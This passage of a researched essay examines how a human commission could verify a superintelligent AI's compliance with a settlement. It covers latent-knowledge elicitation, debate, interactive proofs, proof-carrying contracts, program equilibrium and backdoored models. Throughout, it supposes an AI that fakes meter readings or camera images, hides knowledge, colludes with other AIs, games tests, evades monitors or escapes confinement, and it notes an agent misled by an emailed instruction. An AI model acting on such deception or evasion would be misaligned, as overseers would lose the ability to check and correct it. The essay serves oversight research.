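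The AI could make the same argument to the commission, because a map of its power stations is also a list of targets. If it expected an attack, it might shut off the meters while still keeping within its limits. The settlement should therefore specify in advance what happens when the evidence stops, for instance that no new territory opens until inspectors have measured everything again. Inspectors can recount a stock they measured before the gap, but they can't recover a record of what the AI built and moved while nobody was watching.

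### The diamond in the vault

The agency knows that it can't see what is happening in Iran. False evidence is more dangerous when the instruments seem to be working. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, a 2021 report by the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit founded by Paul Christiano, describes the AI version of this problem. An AI controls a vault that holds a diamond, and humans judge its work from camera images. If a thief or the AI itself stole the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the camera, the humans would think the diamond was safe.

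Suppose the AI contains a model that predicts what the cameras will show. To predict well, the model probably has to track whether the diamond is there, and ARC calls that information latent knowledge. Humans could train a second program, the reporter, to answer questions by reading the model's internal state, using questions they already know the answers to. But two different reporters would answer all of those questions correctly. One would report the model's information about the diamond, and the other would predict what a human looking at the images would believe. Their answers differ only when the images fool the humans, and humans can't supply correct answers for those cases. ARC wanted a method that would reliably produce the first reporter. In early 2022 it awarded $274,000 for partial ideas, none of which solved the problem.

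Other methods work some of the time. In 2022 Collin Burns and colleagues searched inside language models for a signal that behaved like truth, always giving opposite values to a statement and its negation. On average, answers read from this signal were slightly more accurate than the models' own answers to yes-or-no questions. But Google DeepMind researchers showed in 2023 that other features can also fit this pattern. When they added the opinion of a character called Alice to each text, the method could detect her opinion instead of the truth.

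*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (2023) represents the vault as short computer programs. Each program measures how shiny the vault's shiniest object is, how hard its hardest object is, and whether the vault's printed description contains the word "Diamond". In one honest case, a guard adds a piece of shiny glass, a robber takes the glass, and the diamond stays. In one dishonest case, the robber takes the diamond and leaves a rock as hard as the diamond, while altered code fakes the other two readings. All three measurements are positive in both cases, and the task is to tell the cases apart using the internal state of a model that predicts the measurements. The best methods beat simple ones on most of the tests but still made many mistakes.

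In another experiment in 2023, researchers trained models to give wrong answers whenever the name Bob appeared in the question. A simple probe of the models' internal state, trained only on questions without Bob, recovered most of what the models still knew. In 2025, researchers trained models to use a secret, such as the user's sex, while denying knowing it. They could often extract the secret, for example by writing the first words of the model's answer and letting it continue.

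In these experiments the researchers planted the deception or knew the truth, so they could measure how well the method worked. With a superintelligence, the commission would need the method for cases where it could not check the answers. The experiments are good evidence that models can contain information they don't reveal in their answers, but weak evidence that humans could extract it from a mind trying to hide it.

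### Three channels or one

The commission could instead add more evidence channels, the routes by which information reaches it, and hope that the AI can't deceive all of them. Suppose that it has power meters, thermal images and delivery records, and that each misses a violation 20% of the time. If their failures are independent, all three miss it with probability

0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008, or 0.8%.

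Now suppose that all three send their data through one computer system, and that there is a 30% chance that a violator controls it. A violator who controls the system can make every reading look normal. Otherwise the three channels work as before. The chance that all of them miss the violation is

0.3 + 0.7 × 0.008 = 0.3056, or about 31%.

The shared system makes a miss 38 times as likely. The commission cares more about how likely a violation is after an all-clear. Suppose that it thought beforehand that there was a 10% chance of a violation, and that a compliant AI always gets an all-clear. With independent channels, the chance afterwards is

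(0.1 × 0.008) / (0.1 × 0.008 + 0.9) = 0.09%, or about 0.1%.

With the shared system, it is

(0.1 × 0.3056) / (0.1 × 0.3056 + 0.9) = 3.3%.

A single channel that the violator couldn't reach would miss a violation 20% of the time, but the chance of a violation after its all-clear would be 2.2%, compared with 3.3% for the shared system. Adding better instruments to the shared system would barely help, since even perfect ones would leave the chance at 3.2%. Adding one ordinary instrument outside that system would cut it to 0.7%.

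Nobody can measure the 30% figure. For a superintelligence it might be 90%, in which case the chance of a violation after an all-clear would be 9.1%, and the commission would have learned almost nothing.

### Software and other shared causes

Instruments from different manufacturers may still share software. AI systems now write much of the world's new code, including some of the code in instruments and in the tools for testing them. In April 2025 Google's chief executive said that engineers had accepted AI suggestions in more than 30% of the company's new code, and the share has risen since. If the same family of AI models wrote the code for the power meters, the satellites and the database, all of them could contain the same flaw or deliberate back door.

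Reading a program's code may not reveal a back door. In 1984 the computer scientist Ken Thompson described how to rig a compiler, the program that turns human-written code into machine instructions. His compiler added a back door whenever it compiled the program that checks passwords. It also added the rigging whenever it compiled a clean version of itself, so nothing suspicious remained in any code people could read. Engineers can look for this by compiling the same code with a second, unrelated compiler and comparing the results. The test needs a compiler that the AI had no part in making, and those will become rarer.

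People who work separately still make some of the same mistakes. In a 1986 experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had students at two universities write 27 versions of one program, and ran each version on a million test cases. Several versions failed on the same case far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent. In a 2025 comparison of language models, two models that both answered a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on one set of questions. By Goldman's test, agreement between such models is weaker evidence than it seems.

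The commission could reduce these dependencies in several ways, and each has a cost.

| Source of evidence | Why the AI would find it harder to shape | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanical meters made before the AI existed | They contain no software | People must travel to read them; spare parts run out |
| Heat and fuel deliveries measured from outside | A power station can't run without using fuel and releasing heat | They show how much power the AI uses, but not what for |
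| Instruments from rival makers with no shared parts or code | One intrusion doesn't reach them all | The commission pays several times, and the makers may still share mistakes |
| Devices chosen at random for dismantling | The AI can't know which ones to leave clean | The devices are lost, and the examiners may not recognise the sabotage |
| Witnesses who report in person | Their accounts don't pass through a computer | Reports are slow and patchy, and the AI can influence people |
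| Another AI with opposing interests | It may understand what humans can't | It may share the first AI's errors or make a deal with it |
| Offline copies of readings in several countries | The AI can't rewrite old readings unnoticed | The copies may preserve readings that were false from the start |

Checking fuel and heat is probably the most efficient way to verify the resource limit, because both have to be consistent with the reported power output. Roughly two thirds of the energy in a coal station's fuel leaves as waste heat. If the AI reported 1 gigawatt from a station that was really producing 2, it would also have to hide the extra coal trains and the extra warming of the river, which the commission could measure with a thermometer.

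Breaking the promise to stay out of schools and elections would leave no such physical trace, so the commission would depend much more on witnesses. For both terms, it would need to buy its meters and train people to repair them before the AI ran the factories that make meters.

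## Checking claims that are too hard to work out oneself

A thermometer in a river can show that a power station is running, but some of the AI's claims will rest on calculations that no human could repeat. It might report that a new layout for the grid keeps every hospital supplied if any two lines fail, or that none of the ten million instructions it deposited last month paid a political campaign. The commission can sometimes check such claims without redoing the calculations. Complexity theorists have shown that a weak verifier can test some claims made by a much stronger prover (the party trying to convince it), even if the prover is willing to lie.

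### Certificates and random questions

Suppose the commission asks the AI to schedule visits to 200 schools so that no technician has to be in two places at once. Finding a schedule may take an enormous search, but a clerk can check a finished one in an afternoon. The schedule is a certificate, a short piece of evidence that lets a checker confirm a claim quickly. In complexity theory, NP is the class of problems in which every "yes" answer has such a certificate.

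If the AI instead reports that no such schedule exists, it has no example to show as proof. Nobody knows how to give a short, checkable proof of every such claim, and most computer scientists think it is impossible.

In 1985 Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced interactive proofs, in which a verifier asks the prover random questions and accepts a small chance of being fooled. Suppose the AI claims that two water samples differ in a way that no human laboratory can detect. A technician tosses a coin in private to choose a sample, hands it over without its label, and asks which one it is. If the samples are identical, the AI can only guess, and it has about one chance in a million of guessing right 20 times in a row. If it succeeds, the technician can be almost certain that the samples differ but still can't see how. The test doesn't work if the AI can see the coin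 or a scratch on one of the bottles.

MIT's *SumCheck* (2026), a set of lecture notes, gives two conditions that an interactive proof must meet. An honest prover must convince the verifier of a true claim at least two thirds of the time, and no prover, however powerful, can convince her of a false one more than a third of the time. The second condition limits the soundness error, which is the greatest chance that the verifier accepts a false claim. The exact fractions don't matter, because the verifier can repeat the proof and take the majority result, which brings both kinds of error as close to zero as she likes.

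Adi Shamir proved in 1990 that interactive proofs cover exactly the problems in a class called PSPACE, a result written as IP = PSPACE. PSPACE contains every problem that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. It includes the claims that no schedule exists and that one player can force a win in a game of limited length. A grandmaster with enough computing power could therefore convince a novice that a position is a forced win, without the novice examining every line of play.

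### The sum-check protocol

Shamir's proof relies on the sum-check protocol, which *Distributed Statistical Zero-Knowledge Proofs via Sumcheck* (2026) credits to Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan. The prover claims to know the sum of a formula over a huge number of inputs, and the verifier checks the claim by evaluating the formula only once, at a random point.

A verifier might want to check the sum of g(x, y) = 2xy + x + 3 over the four cases where x and y are each 0 or 1. All arithmetic is modulo 17, so only the remainder after division by 17 counts, and 26 is the same as 9. The four values are 3, 3, 4 and 6, which sum to 16. A verifier could easily add four numbers, but the same method of checking works when there are far too many to add.

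The prover first claims a total, then sends a formula in x alone, which should be g(x, 0) + g(x, 1) = 4x + 6. The verifier checks that the formula's values at 0 and 1 add up to the claimed total. Then she picks a random value of x, and the prover has to send a formula in y that agrees with what it has already sent. The table compares an honest prover with one that falsely claims a total of 12.

| Step | Honest prover, total 16 | Lying prover, total 12 |
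|---|---|---|
| Prover sends a formula in x | 4x + 6 | 2x + 5 |
| Verifier adds its values at 0 and 1 | 6 + 10 = 16, correct | 5 + 7 = 12, as claimed |
| Verifier picks x = 5 and works out the formula there | 26 = 9 | 15 |
| Prover sends a formula in y | 10y + 8 | y + 7 |
| Verifier adds its values at 0 and 1 | 8 + 18 = 26 = 9, correct | 7 + 8 = 15, as claimed |
| Verifier picks y = 3 and works out the formula there | 38 = 4 | 10 |
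| Verifier calculates g(5, 3) herself | 38 = 4, accepts | 4, not 10, rejects |

The liar passes every check except the last. To claim a total of 12, it had to send a wrong formula in x, and once the verifier picked x = 5, it had to send a wrong formula in y to match. It would have escaped only if the verifier had happened to pick a point where the wrong formula gives the right value. For the first formula that point is x = 8, where the wrong formula, 2x + 5, and the correct one, 4x + 6, both equal 4. If the verifier had picked 8, the liar could have told the truth from then on.

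Two different straight lines agree at no more than one of the 17 values. The liar therefore has at most a 1/17 chance of escaping in each round, and at most 2/17, or about 12%, over both. In general, if the formula has m variables, none raised to a power above d, and the arithmetic uses F values, the liar's chance of escaping, called the soundness error, is at most md/F. *Formal Verification of the Sumcheck Protocol* (2024) explains why it matters how one measures the power. The term 2xy has a total degree of 2, which would give a bound of 4/17, but x and y each appear only to the first power, so the tighter bound of 2/17 holds.

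A larger modulus makes the chance of error negligible. With 100 variables, the sum has 2^100 terms, about 10^30, which is too many for anyone to add up. If the modulus is a 128-bit prime, a liar escapes detection with a probability of less than one in 10^36, and the verifier has to check only 100 short formulas and calculate g once.

All of this depends on the prover not knowing the random choices in advance. If the liar had known that the verifier would pick x = 5, it could have sent 12x. Its values at 0 and 1 add up to the claimed 12, and its value at x = 5 is 60, which reduces to 9, the true value. The liar could then have passed every later check by answering truthfully. The commission would have to protect these random choices as carefully as the ones that set its inspection schedule.

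Many claims that don't look like sums can be turned into sums. For the schedule, a programmer can write a formula that equals 1 for every workable schedule and 0 for every other. The claim that no workable schedule exists then becomes the claim that the formula's values over all schedules add up to 0. Shamir's prover may need more time than even a superintelligence would have. In 2008 Goldwasser, Yael Kalai and Guy Rothblum used sum-check to build a "doubly efficient" proof for calculations that computers can split into many parallel parts. Its prover does only moderately more work than the calculation itself, and its verifier does little more than read the data once. If the commission holds a fixed copy of the ten million instructions and a list of campaign accounts, the AI could use this kind of proof to show that no instruction in that copy paid any of those accounts.

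### Two provers in separate rooms

Police question suspects separately because two people find it harder than one to keep a false story consistent. In 1988 Goldwasser and three colleagues applied the same idea to proofs.

Suppose the AI claims that 40 districts with 100 shared borders can use three radio frequencies without any two neighbours using the same one. If the verifier asks one prover about one border at a time, the prover can change its plan with each question and always name two different frequencies. With two provers, she asks the first for the frequencies on both sides of a random border, and the second for the frequency of one of those two districts. The first prover's two frequencies must differ, and both provers must give the same frequency for the district they were both asked about.

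The second prover doesn't know which border the verifier has picked, so its answers amount to a single plan. If no workable plan exists, that plan has at least one clash, and the verifier picks the clashing border at least one time in 100. To hide the clash, the first prover has to contradict the second prover's plan about one of the two districts, and the verifier asks the second prover about that district half of the time. She therefore catches a lie with probability at least 1/200 in each round, and more than 99% over 1,000 rounds.

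Anyone could read a plan for 40 districts, but the method also works for certificates much too long to read. László Babai, Fortnow and Lund proved that two provers can convince a verifier of any true claim in the class NEXPTIME, which almost certainly includes claims that no single prover could convince it of.

Two copies of the same AI could serve as the provers, since the provers may plan their strategy together beforehand, but they must not communicate once the questions begin. Distance can guarantee this for a short time. A signal takes at least 10 milliseconds to travel 3,000 kilometres, so if the commission questions machines that far apart at the same moment and accepts only answers that arrive within 10 milliseconds, neither answer can depend on the other question. Greater intelligence wouldn't help a prover get around this limit, which is true of few other defences.

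*Aligning Artificial Superintelligence via a Multi-Box Protocol* (Negozio, 2025) proposes using separation to check much vaguer claims. It isolates several very different superintelligences, which can interact only by posting to a shared record. Each may post an argument that it is aligned with human values, and the others judge whether the argument is valid. Negozio reasons that liars who can't communicate directly will lie in different ways, so the largest group that keeps agreeing must be telling the truth. That group's verdicts decide which superintelligences gain reputation and which are released.

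Negozio proves this works under his assumptions. If two honest members each make mistakes 10% of the time, they agree on 82% of judgements. He assumes any pair with a dishonest member agrees exactly half the time. With ten superintelligences and 500 judgements, the chance of picking the wrong group is then at most about 0.4%.

Negozio's proposal depends heavily on that assumption, which is implausible. If six of the ten approved every argument, they would always agree with each other and outvote the four honest ones, without communicating. A patient liar could also judge 499 arguments honestly and lie only about the one that mattered. Existing AI models often choose the same wrong answer, so it isn't safe to assume independence by default. Negozio acknowledges that he hasn't shown how to make superintelligences different enough or how to confine them, and that keeping many of them raises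 the risk that at least one escapes.

### Debate between AIs

Sum-check needs a formula, and most of the commission's questions don't have one. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed that two AIs debate a question while a human judges. Each debater tries to win, so each has a reason to expose the other's errors, and the judge only has to understand the final point in dispute.

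Suppose one debater says a million meter readings add up to 9.8 gigawatts, and the other says the total is higher. The first gives subtotals for 100 regions, and the second picks the one it thinks is false. The first breaks that region into 100 stations, the second picks a station, and the first breaks it into 100 meters. The judge reads 300 numbers, checks that each list adds up, and sends someone to read one meter. The opponent's choices replace the random questions in sum-check.

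Irving and colleagues showed that if both debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly, a judge with modest resources can settle any question in PSPACE, whereas with only one adviser the judge can settle only questions in NP. They also tested debate on a weak image classifier that saw only six pixels of a handwritten digit. When two debaters chose the pixels, the classifier's accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9%.

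Beth Barnes pointed out in 2020 that debate can fail because real debaters have limited computing power. A dishonest debater can make an argument with a thousand steps, one of which is false, so that neither debater can find the false step. For instance, each step might say that a certain 600-digit number has no prime factor ending in 7, when neither debater can factor numbers that long. The honest debater may know from other evidence that the conclusion is false, so there must be an error somewhere. But she can't point to it, and a judge who checks one step at random has a 0.1% chance of finding it. Saying that there must be a mistake somewhere doesn't help her, because a dishonest critic could say the same about a correct argument. Researchers call this the obfuscated-arguments problem.

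In 2023, Jonah Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed doubly-efficient debate, in which the honest debater can win with a realistic amount of computing even against an opponent with exponentially more. The honest debater has to be able to carry out the task step by step, so that the judge can settle a dispute by checking one step. According to *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026), this requirement limits the problems the method can handle.

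*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) presents a second protocol. The prover still breaks its claim into steps, but its opponent, the estimator, now gives each step a probability of being true instead of having to find the false one. In a thousand-step argument with one error it can't locate, the estimator can give every step 99.9%, which implies that about one step is false. The prover can then pick a step and argue that the estimate is wrong, but it gains nothing if it can't locate the error either.

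The guarantee holds only for stable arguments, whose conclusions barely change when the estimates for their steps change slightly. A correct proof that depends on all of its thousand steps isn't stable, since lowering the estimate for each step from 100% to 99.9% sharply lowers the estimate for the conclusion. An honest prover would have to find a stable argument instead, such as one with several independent lines of evidence, and some true claims may not have one.

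A debate also needs opponents whose interests really conflict. Two AIs might both prefer that humans not know something, and then neither would raise it. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) adds that even honest debaters can pursue hidden aims by choosing what to say, or reveal information they shouldn't.

### What happens when weaker judges listen

The early experiments gave the debaters information that the judge lacked. In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues had two AI models debate questions about a story that only the debaters had read. Human judges answered 88% of the questions correctly, compared with 60% without help, and weaker AI judges answered 76%, compared with 48%. The debaters could quote the story, so part of the gain came from passing on evidence. When Zachary Kenton and colleagues gave the judge the same information as the debaters, the gains mostly shrank or disappeared.

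*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) studied this harder case. One AI answered a programming problem or a visual puzzle, a second agreed or disagreed with the answer, and a weaker AI judged whether it was correct. The researchers compared this with consultancy, in which the first AI defends its answer unopposed. In three of five pairings of strong and weak models, the second AI's criticism raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points out of 100, mainly because the judge accepted fewer wrong answers. In the other two pairings, it made no difference.

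The critic helped only when it was better than the judge at spotting wrong answers and the judge checked its objections. In the two failures, the judge mostly reported that the critic disagreed, without investigating. The commission would make the same mistake if it counted AIs for and against a claim instead of testing the objection that one of them raised. Elasky and colleagues also found that one critique gave nearly all the benefit and that further rounds of rebuttal added nothing. They acknowledge that five pairings aren't enough to establish a rule. The study also used programming problems, which have answers that a computer can test.

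*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments in which 507 people without expert knowledge judged debates between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. Each person first chose between two claims about a scientific or technological development, such as whether American policy in the 1970s had restricted an existing market for supersonic airliners. The researchers arranged for about half of the people to start with a false belief about the general topic. The judges then read a debate in which each copy defended one of the claims in three turns of at most 100 words, and chose again.

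After debate, judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, a change that would happen by chance only about 3% of the time if debate had no effect. Even so, more than four in ten judges chose the wrong one of two answers. With a single AI arguing for one side, accuracy didn't improve (51.3% before, 48.8% after). When groups of judges combined their answers by a weighted vote, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Carro and colleagues also say that the benefit carried over to related questions, but that gain, from 50.6% to 58.4%, wasn't distinguishable from chance in their own test.

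AI judges gained less reliably. In one comparison, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, although that fall could be due to chance. When several copies of one AI deliberated together, those in the minority gave up a right answer more often than they corrected a wrong one. Carro and colleagues found the reverse in panels of different models.

None of these judges faced anything like a superintelligence. Elasky and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Joshua Engels and others that tested four games in which weaker AIs oversaw stronger ones. Debate worked best when the gap in ability was the same, but every method became less successful as the overseen AI grew stronger. Training may add another problem, since debaters trained to win in front of a weak judge have also learned to exploit its mistakes. A debate would help the commission find objections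 worth checking, but it would be a poor way to settle whether they are right.

### Acts that carry their own proofs

Proof-carrying code, which George Necula introduced in 1997, relies on proofs being easier to check than to find. A program from an untrusted source arrives with a mathematical proof that it is safe, for example that it never writes to other programs' memory. A small program on the recipient's computer checks the proof before the code runs, so the recipient doesn't need to know who wrote the code or why.

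Proof assistants such as Lean and Rocq let people write mathematical statements and proofs in a formal language. A small checker accepts a proof only if each step follows from fixed rules. AI models are now good at writing such proofs. In 2026 Zoe Paraskevopoulou used a language model to develop a long proof in Rocq that a compiler works correctly. Because the checker has confirmed every step, a reader doesn't have to trust the model or follow its argument, but she still has to decide whether the statement says what "works correctly" should mean. Even a correct proof about the compiler's source code wouldn't rule out a back door like Ken Thompson's, hidden in the compiled program.

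Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Contracts*, extend the method from programs to acts. An AI agent works inside a sealed environment called the Airlock and can affect the world only by asking the Airlock to do something. Each request must come with a proof that the act keeps the contract in every outcome that the Airlock's model of its tools allows, and the Airlock carries out the act only if the proof is valid.

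In their example, a family's AI hires a travel agency's AI to arrange a trip and a visa. The agent may spend at most 2,000 euros, may send the passport only to the consulate, and may book only hotels that an agreed assessor has rated at least 7 out of 10. The agent first tries to book a hotel that pays the agency a commission. The hotel has no rating, so no valid proof exists, and the booking fails. The assessor then rates it 5, and asking again returns the same rating. Later the agent follows an email's instructions to send the passport to another address, and the Airlock rejects that too. The Airlock doesn't have to detect that the agent is greedy or has been tricked. Ciliberto and colleagues prove that the contract holds for any agent, however hostile.

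The proof holds only if the checker is correct, the model of each tool covers everything the tool can do, the Airlock's records describe the world accurately, and the agent can act only through the Airlock. The design is new, and the researchers haven't yet tested whether agents can find the proofs quickly enough for practical work.

The commission could treat the electricity limit in the same way. If the limit is 10 gigawatts and the AI's registered stations can already produce 9.5, a request to start a station that adds 0.4 would pass, and a request for 0.6 would fail. This is the rule of prior permission, except that the plan is checked by a program, which can't get tired or be persuaded. But the rule binds the AI only if it can't build a station without asking, and an AI that already runs much of the economy is not in a sealed environment. The Airlock would work better for things humans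 still control, such as opening the next stage of territory, paying money from escrow or launching from a human spaceport. A superintelligence might also find a flaw in the checker that lets it prove anything, so the commission would want several checkers written independently by different people.

### The formal claim and the intended term

All of these methods except debate and Negozio's protocol need a claim written in a formal language, so someone has to translate "The AI is keeping the agreement" into that language. The translation can go wrong even in a simple case. In Lean, subtraction between natural numbers never goes below zero, so 10 − 50 equals 0. If a drafter wrote the 10-gigawatt electricity limit as "10 minus the gigawatts used is at least 0" and counted in natural numbers, the AI could give a correct proof of this statement while using 50 gigawatts.

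Ciliberto and colleagues give the less technical example of a travel contract that requires a flight and a hotel but doesn't require their dates or destinations to match. An agent could fulfil it by booking a useless trip. They suggest having other AIs search for outcomes that obey the formal clauses but defeat their purpose, and showing these to the parties before they sign. If a superintelligence were looking for the loophole, the AIs doing this search would probably be less capable than it.

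A formal proof also covers only what is in the record. An interactive proof can establish that no action recorded in a fixed set of data broke the terms, but it can't show that the data are complete. The amount that falls outside the proof differs for each of the settlement's six clauses.

| Clause | What a program could check | What a proof could not show |
|---|---|---|
| At most 10 gigawatts from registered plants | That the metered total never passes 10 | That the meters are right and no other plant exists |
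| No machines outside registered sites | That every machine on the AI's list has a registered address | That the list is complete |
| No device in a listed home, school or court | That no device on the list has connected from those places | That the AI doesn't control a device through somebody else |
| No messages or payments to voters in the 90 days before a vote | Dates, recipients and payments in the deposited records | Whether a message was "about" the vote |
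| A daily copy of every instruction | That a copy arrived each day and matches the recipients' copies | That the AI left nothing out |
| Water, beds and electricity at first-year levels | That each recorded figure is high enough | That the samples represent the whole district |

The electricity, deposit and outcome clauses translate well because their terms are already numbers, dates or exact copies. The clauses on machines and devices translate only for the items on the lists, so they still depend on satellite analysts and visiting technicians. Proving a property of the AI itself, rather than of its records, would avoid the need for complete lists but would be far more ambitious.

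The election clause translates badly because of one word. For such words, Ciliberto and colleagues have the parties appoint an assessor, such as a particular AI model with fixed instructions, whose verdict counts as true under the contract. The commission could appoint one to decide whether a message is about a vote. The formal proof would be as strong as before, but to get around the clause the AI would only have to learn to write a message that sways voters and that the assessor classifies as being about something else, such as gardening.

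## Reading the other party's source code and values

A proof about the AI's records can't show that the AI put everything into them. To remove that doubt, the AI could offer to hand over its program and every number inside it. If the commissioners could tell from this material that the AI would keep both terms, they would hardly need meters or satellites. Game theorists have shown that reading each other's code can lead parties to cooperate when they would otherwise cheat, but only if each can work out from the code what the other will do.

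### Programs that read each other

*If Anyone Builds It* describes the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two arrested partners each decide whether to inform on the other. If both stay silent, each serves two years. If both inform, each serves three. If only one informs, he serves one year and his partner serves four. Informing saves a prisoner a year whatever his partner does, so both inform and serve three years when they could have served two. Game theorists call silence "cooperating" and informing "defecting".

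Suppose each prisoner sends a computer program to choose for him, and each program can read the other's source code before it decides. In 2004 the game theorist Moshe Tennenholtz introduced the idea of a program equilibrium, a pair of programs such that neither player would do better by sending a different one. Two copies of a program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself form such a pair. If one prisoner sends a cheating program, his partner's program detects the different code and defects, so the cheater serves at least three years. Cooperation is therefore stable even if the two meet only once.

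A program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself is also fragile. Andrew Critch points out in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) that adding a harmless comment to one copy would make the other defect against it. In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014), Barasz, Christiano and colleagues studied a more tolerant program called FairBot, which searches for a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with it, and cooperates if and only if it finds one. If its rules of proof never prove anything false, nobody can exploit FairBot, because no proof exists that a defector will cooperate.

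Two FairBots cooperate when they meet, even though each seems to be waiting for proof that the other will cooperate, and mutual defection looks as consistent as mutual cooperation. They cooperate because of a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955, which states that if a formal system can prove "if this system proves P, then P is true", it can also prove P. The argument has five steps.

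1. Let P be the statement "both FairBots cooperate".
2. If a proof of P exists, each FairBot will find from it that the other cooperates, so each will cooperate, and P will be true.
3. Step 2 depends only on what the two programs do, so the formal system can prove step 2 itself.
4. By Löb's theorem, the system can therefore prove P.
5. Each FairBot finds that proof and cooperates.

The two FairBots don't need to share a programming language. Levine (2026) reports in *Math for AI safety* that researchers have since checked such cooperation proofs by computer, but that it is still unknown how long the programs need to search. Levine also describes programs that simulate each other instead of searching for proofs, and occasionally act without simulating so that the process ends. The commission could hardly use that method, because it would have to run a superintelligence before knowing whether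 dealing with one was safe.

Barasz and colleagues also designed PrudentBot, which cooperates with FairBot and with itself but defects against a program that cooperates with everyone. A commission that would issue a clean report whatever the AI was planning would be like that last program. MIRI similarly argues that an AI has no reason to reward humans for releasing it if it later concludes that they would have released any AI. Being able to read the AI would therefore protect humans and also give the AI a reason to keep its word.

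### What a human reader would have to see

MIRI worked on FairBot, and it thinks superintelligences could use such methods with one another but humans could not. *If Anyone Builds It* describes a hypothetical laboratory that has a young AI, and a reckless rival two months from building a superintelligence that would wipe out both humanity and the young AI. The laboratory and its AI would both gain from a deal in which the laboratory lets the AI grow and the AI later gives humans a share of what it controls.

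The AI announces that it has made a binding commitment. Humans would hear the same announcement from an AI that would honour the commitment as a superintelligence and from one that would later decide it was foolish, so the deal fails even for the first AI. MIRI thinks the most realistic case is an AI that keeps its word only to those who can tell promise-keepers from promise-breakers.

Even a sincere AI may be wrong about whether its later self will keep an agreement. MIRI expects that a model trained to talk like an honourable human may keep its deals while it is weak and stop when it becomes far more capable. Commissioners who read the weaker model accurately would find it honest and still misjudge the more capable mind that had to keep the agreement. The same problem could arise if a superintelligence rewrote itself after signing.

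MIRI's claims about what superintelligences could do with one another are weaker. The essay *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* points out that early writers on AI safety imagined advanced AIs with neat designs that a similar mind could inspect. If advanced AIs are instead trained as today's are, they may be opaque even to each other. Humans are far cleverer than salamanders, but no human could predict a salamander's next action from a snapshot of its brain. The essay allows that AIs might later redesign themselves to be easier to read, since they would benefit from being believed. None of this helps the commission, which would have to read a mind more capable than its own.

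Humans would also learn less from disclosure than the phrase "source code" suggests. A present-day AI consists of a fairly short program and a very long list of numbers called weights. Meta's Llama 3.3 model has 70 billion weights, so reading them at one per second would take more than 2,000 years, and no one could identify the model's goals from any single weight. Levine notes that even the engineers who design such models often can't follow the models' thinking except by reading the reasoning the models write out, as investigators did after the attack on Hugging Face.

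### Testing a used car

A buyer doesn't need to understand an engine if she has a good enough test. In MIRI's used-car example, the buyer would pay $8,000 for a car that is worth $10,000 if it works and nothing if it doesn't, so she has to be more than 80% sure that it works. If only half the cars for sale work, she shouldn't buy one unless she can test it.

Now suppose that a mechanic's test passes 95% of working cars. Out of 100 working cars and 100 broken ones, 95 working cars pass. She gains $2,000 on each working car and loses $8,000 on each broken one, so she needs at least four working cars among those that pass for every broken one. That allows at most 95/4 = 23.75 broken cars. The test justifies buying only if it passes fewer than about 24% of broken cars. More generally, the limit is

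(share of working cars that pass) × (working cars ÷ broken cars) × (gain ÷ loss).

If only a quarter of the cars worked, the limit would fall to about 8%. The commission's limit could be much lower, because a failed settlement with a superintelligence might do far more harm than a successful one would do good. If the harm were 99 times the benefit, and a mind were equally likely to be good or bad before the test, the test would have to pass fewer than 1% of bad minds.

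Suppose the mechanic's test passed 10% of ordinary broken cars, well under the buyer's limit of 24%. A dishonest seller who learns how the test works can try it at home, repair only the parts that the mechanic looks at, and bring only broken cars that pass. If a fifth of the broken cars come from such sellers, the share of broken cars that pass rises to 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 28%, which is over the limit, so the buyer should stop buying. The 10% rate no longer holds because it came from cars that nobody had prepared for the test. If every dishonest seller adapts, nearly all broken cars pass and the test is worthless.

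### Limits from mathematics

Rice's theorem, which Henry Rice published in 1953, states that no method can correctly determine, for every program, whether the program's behaviour has a given property, unless every program has that property or none does. For any program Q, one can write a new program that runs Q and, if Q ever finishes, sends messages to voters the day before an election. A method that could always determine whether the new program would break the election clause could also determine whether Q ever finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no method can do that for every program.

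Even with the theorem, it is still possible to prove things about particular programs. Programmers can write programs in a style that makes proofs possible, and the commission could refuse any program that came without a proof, as FairBot does. A network that reads a limited amount of text also has only finitely many possible inputs, so in principle someone could try them all, but a vocabulary of 50,000 words allows about 10^470 sequences of 100 words, far too many to try.

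The program's size and deciding what to prove are therefore bigger obstacles than Rice's theorem. MIRI says that no known theorem is both provable for an AI acting in an unknown environment and strong enough to show that the AI would be good for everyone.

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) showed that whoever trains a model can hide behaviour in it. In the paper's example, a bank hires a company to train a program that approves loans. The company plants a backdoor, so that anyone with a secret key can get a loan approved by changing a few insignificant digits in the application.

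If the bank can only submit applications and see the answers, the company can hide such a change in any model. The altered model looks for a digital signature, a code that is easy to check but that only someone with the key can produce. Without the key, the bank can't feasibly find even one application on which the altered model behaves differently from the original. The difference in difficulty between checking and finding can help a verifier, but here it helps the company hide the change.

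For a bank that can inspect the whole model and its training data, Goldwasser and colleagues proved the guarantee only for certain simple kinds of network. In this case, the company follows the agreed training method except that it secretly chooses the starting numbers, which are supposed to be random. Both results assume that the bank has limited computing power and that certain problems from cryptography and statistics are as hard as most experts believe.

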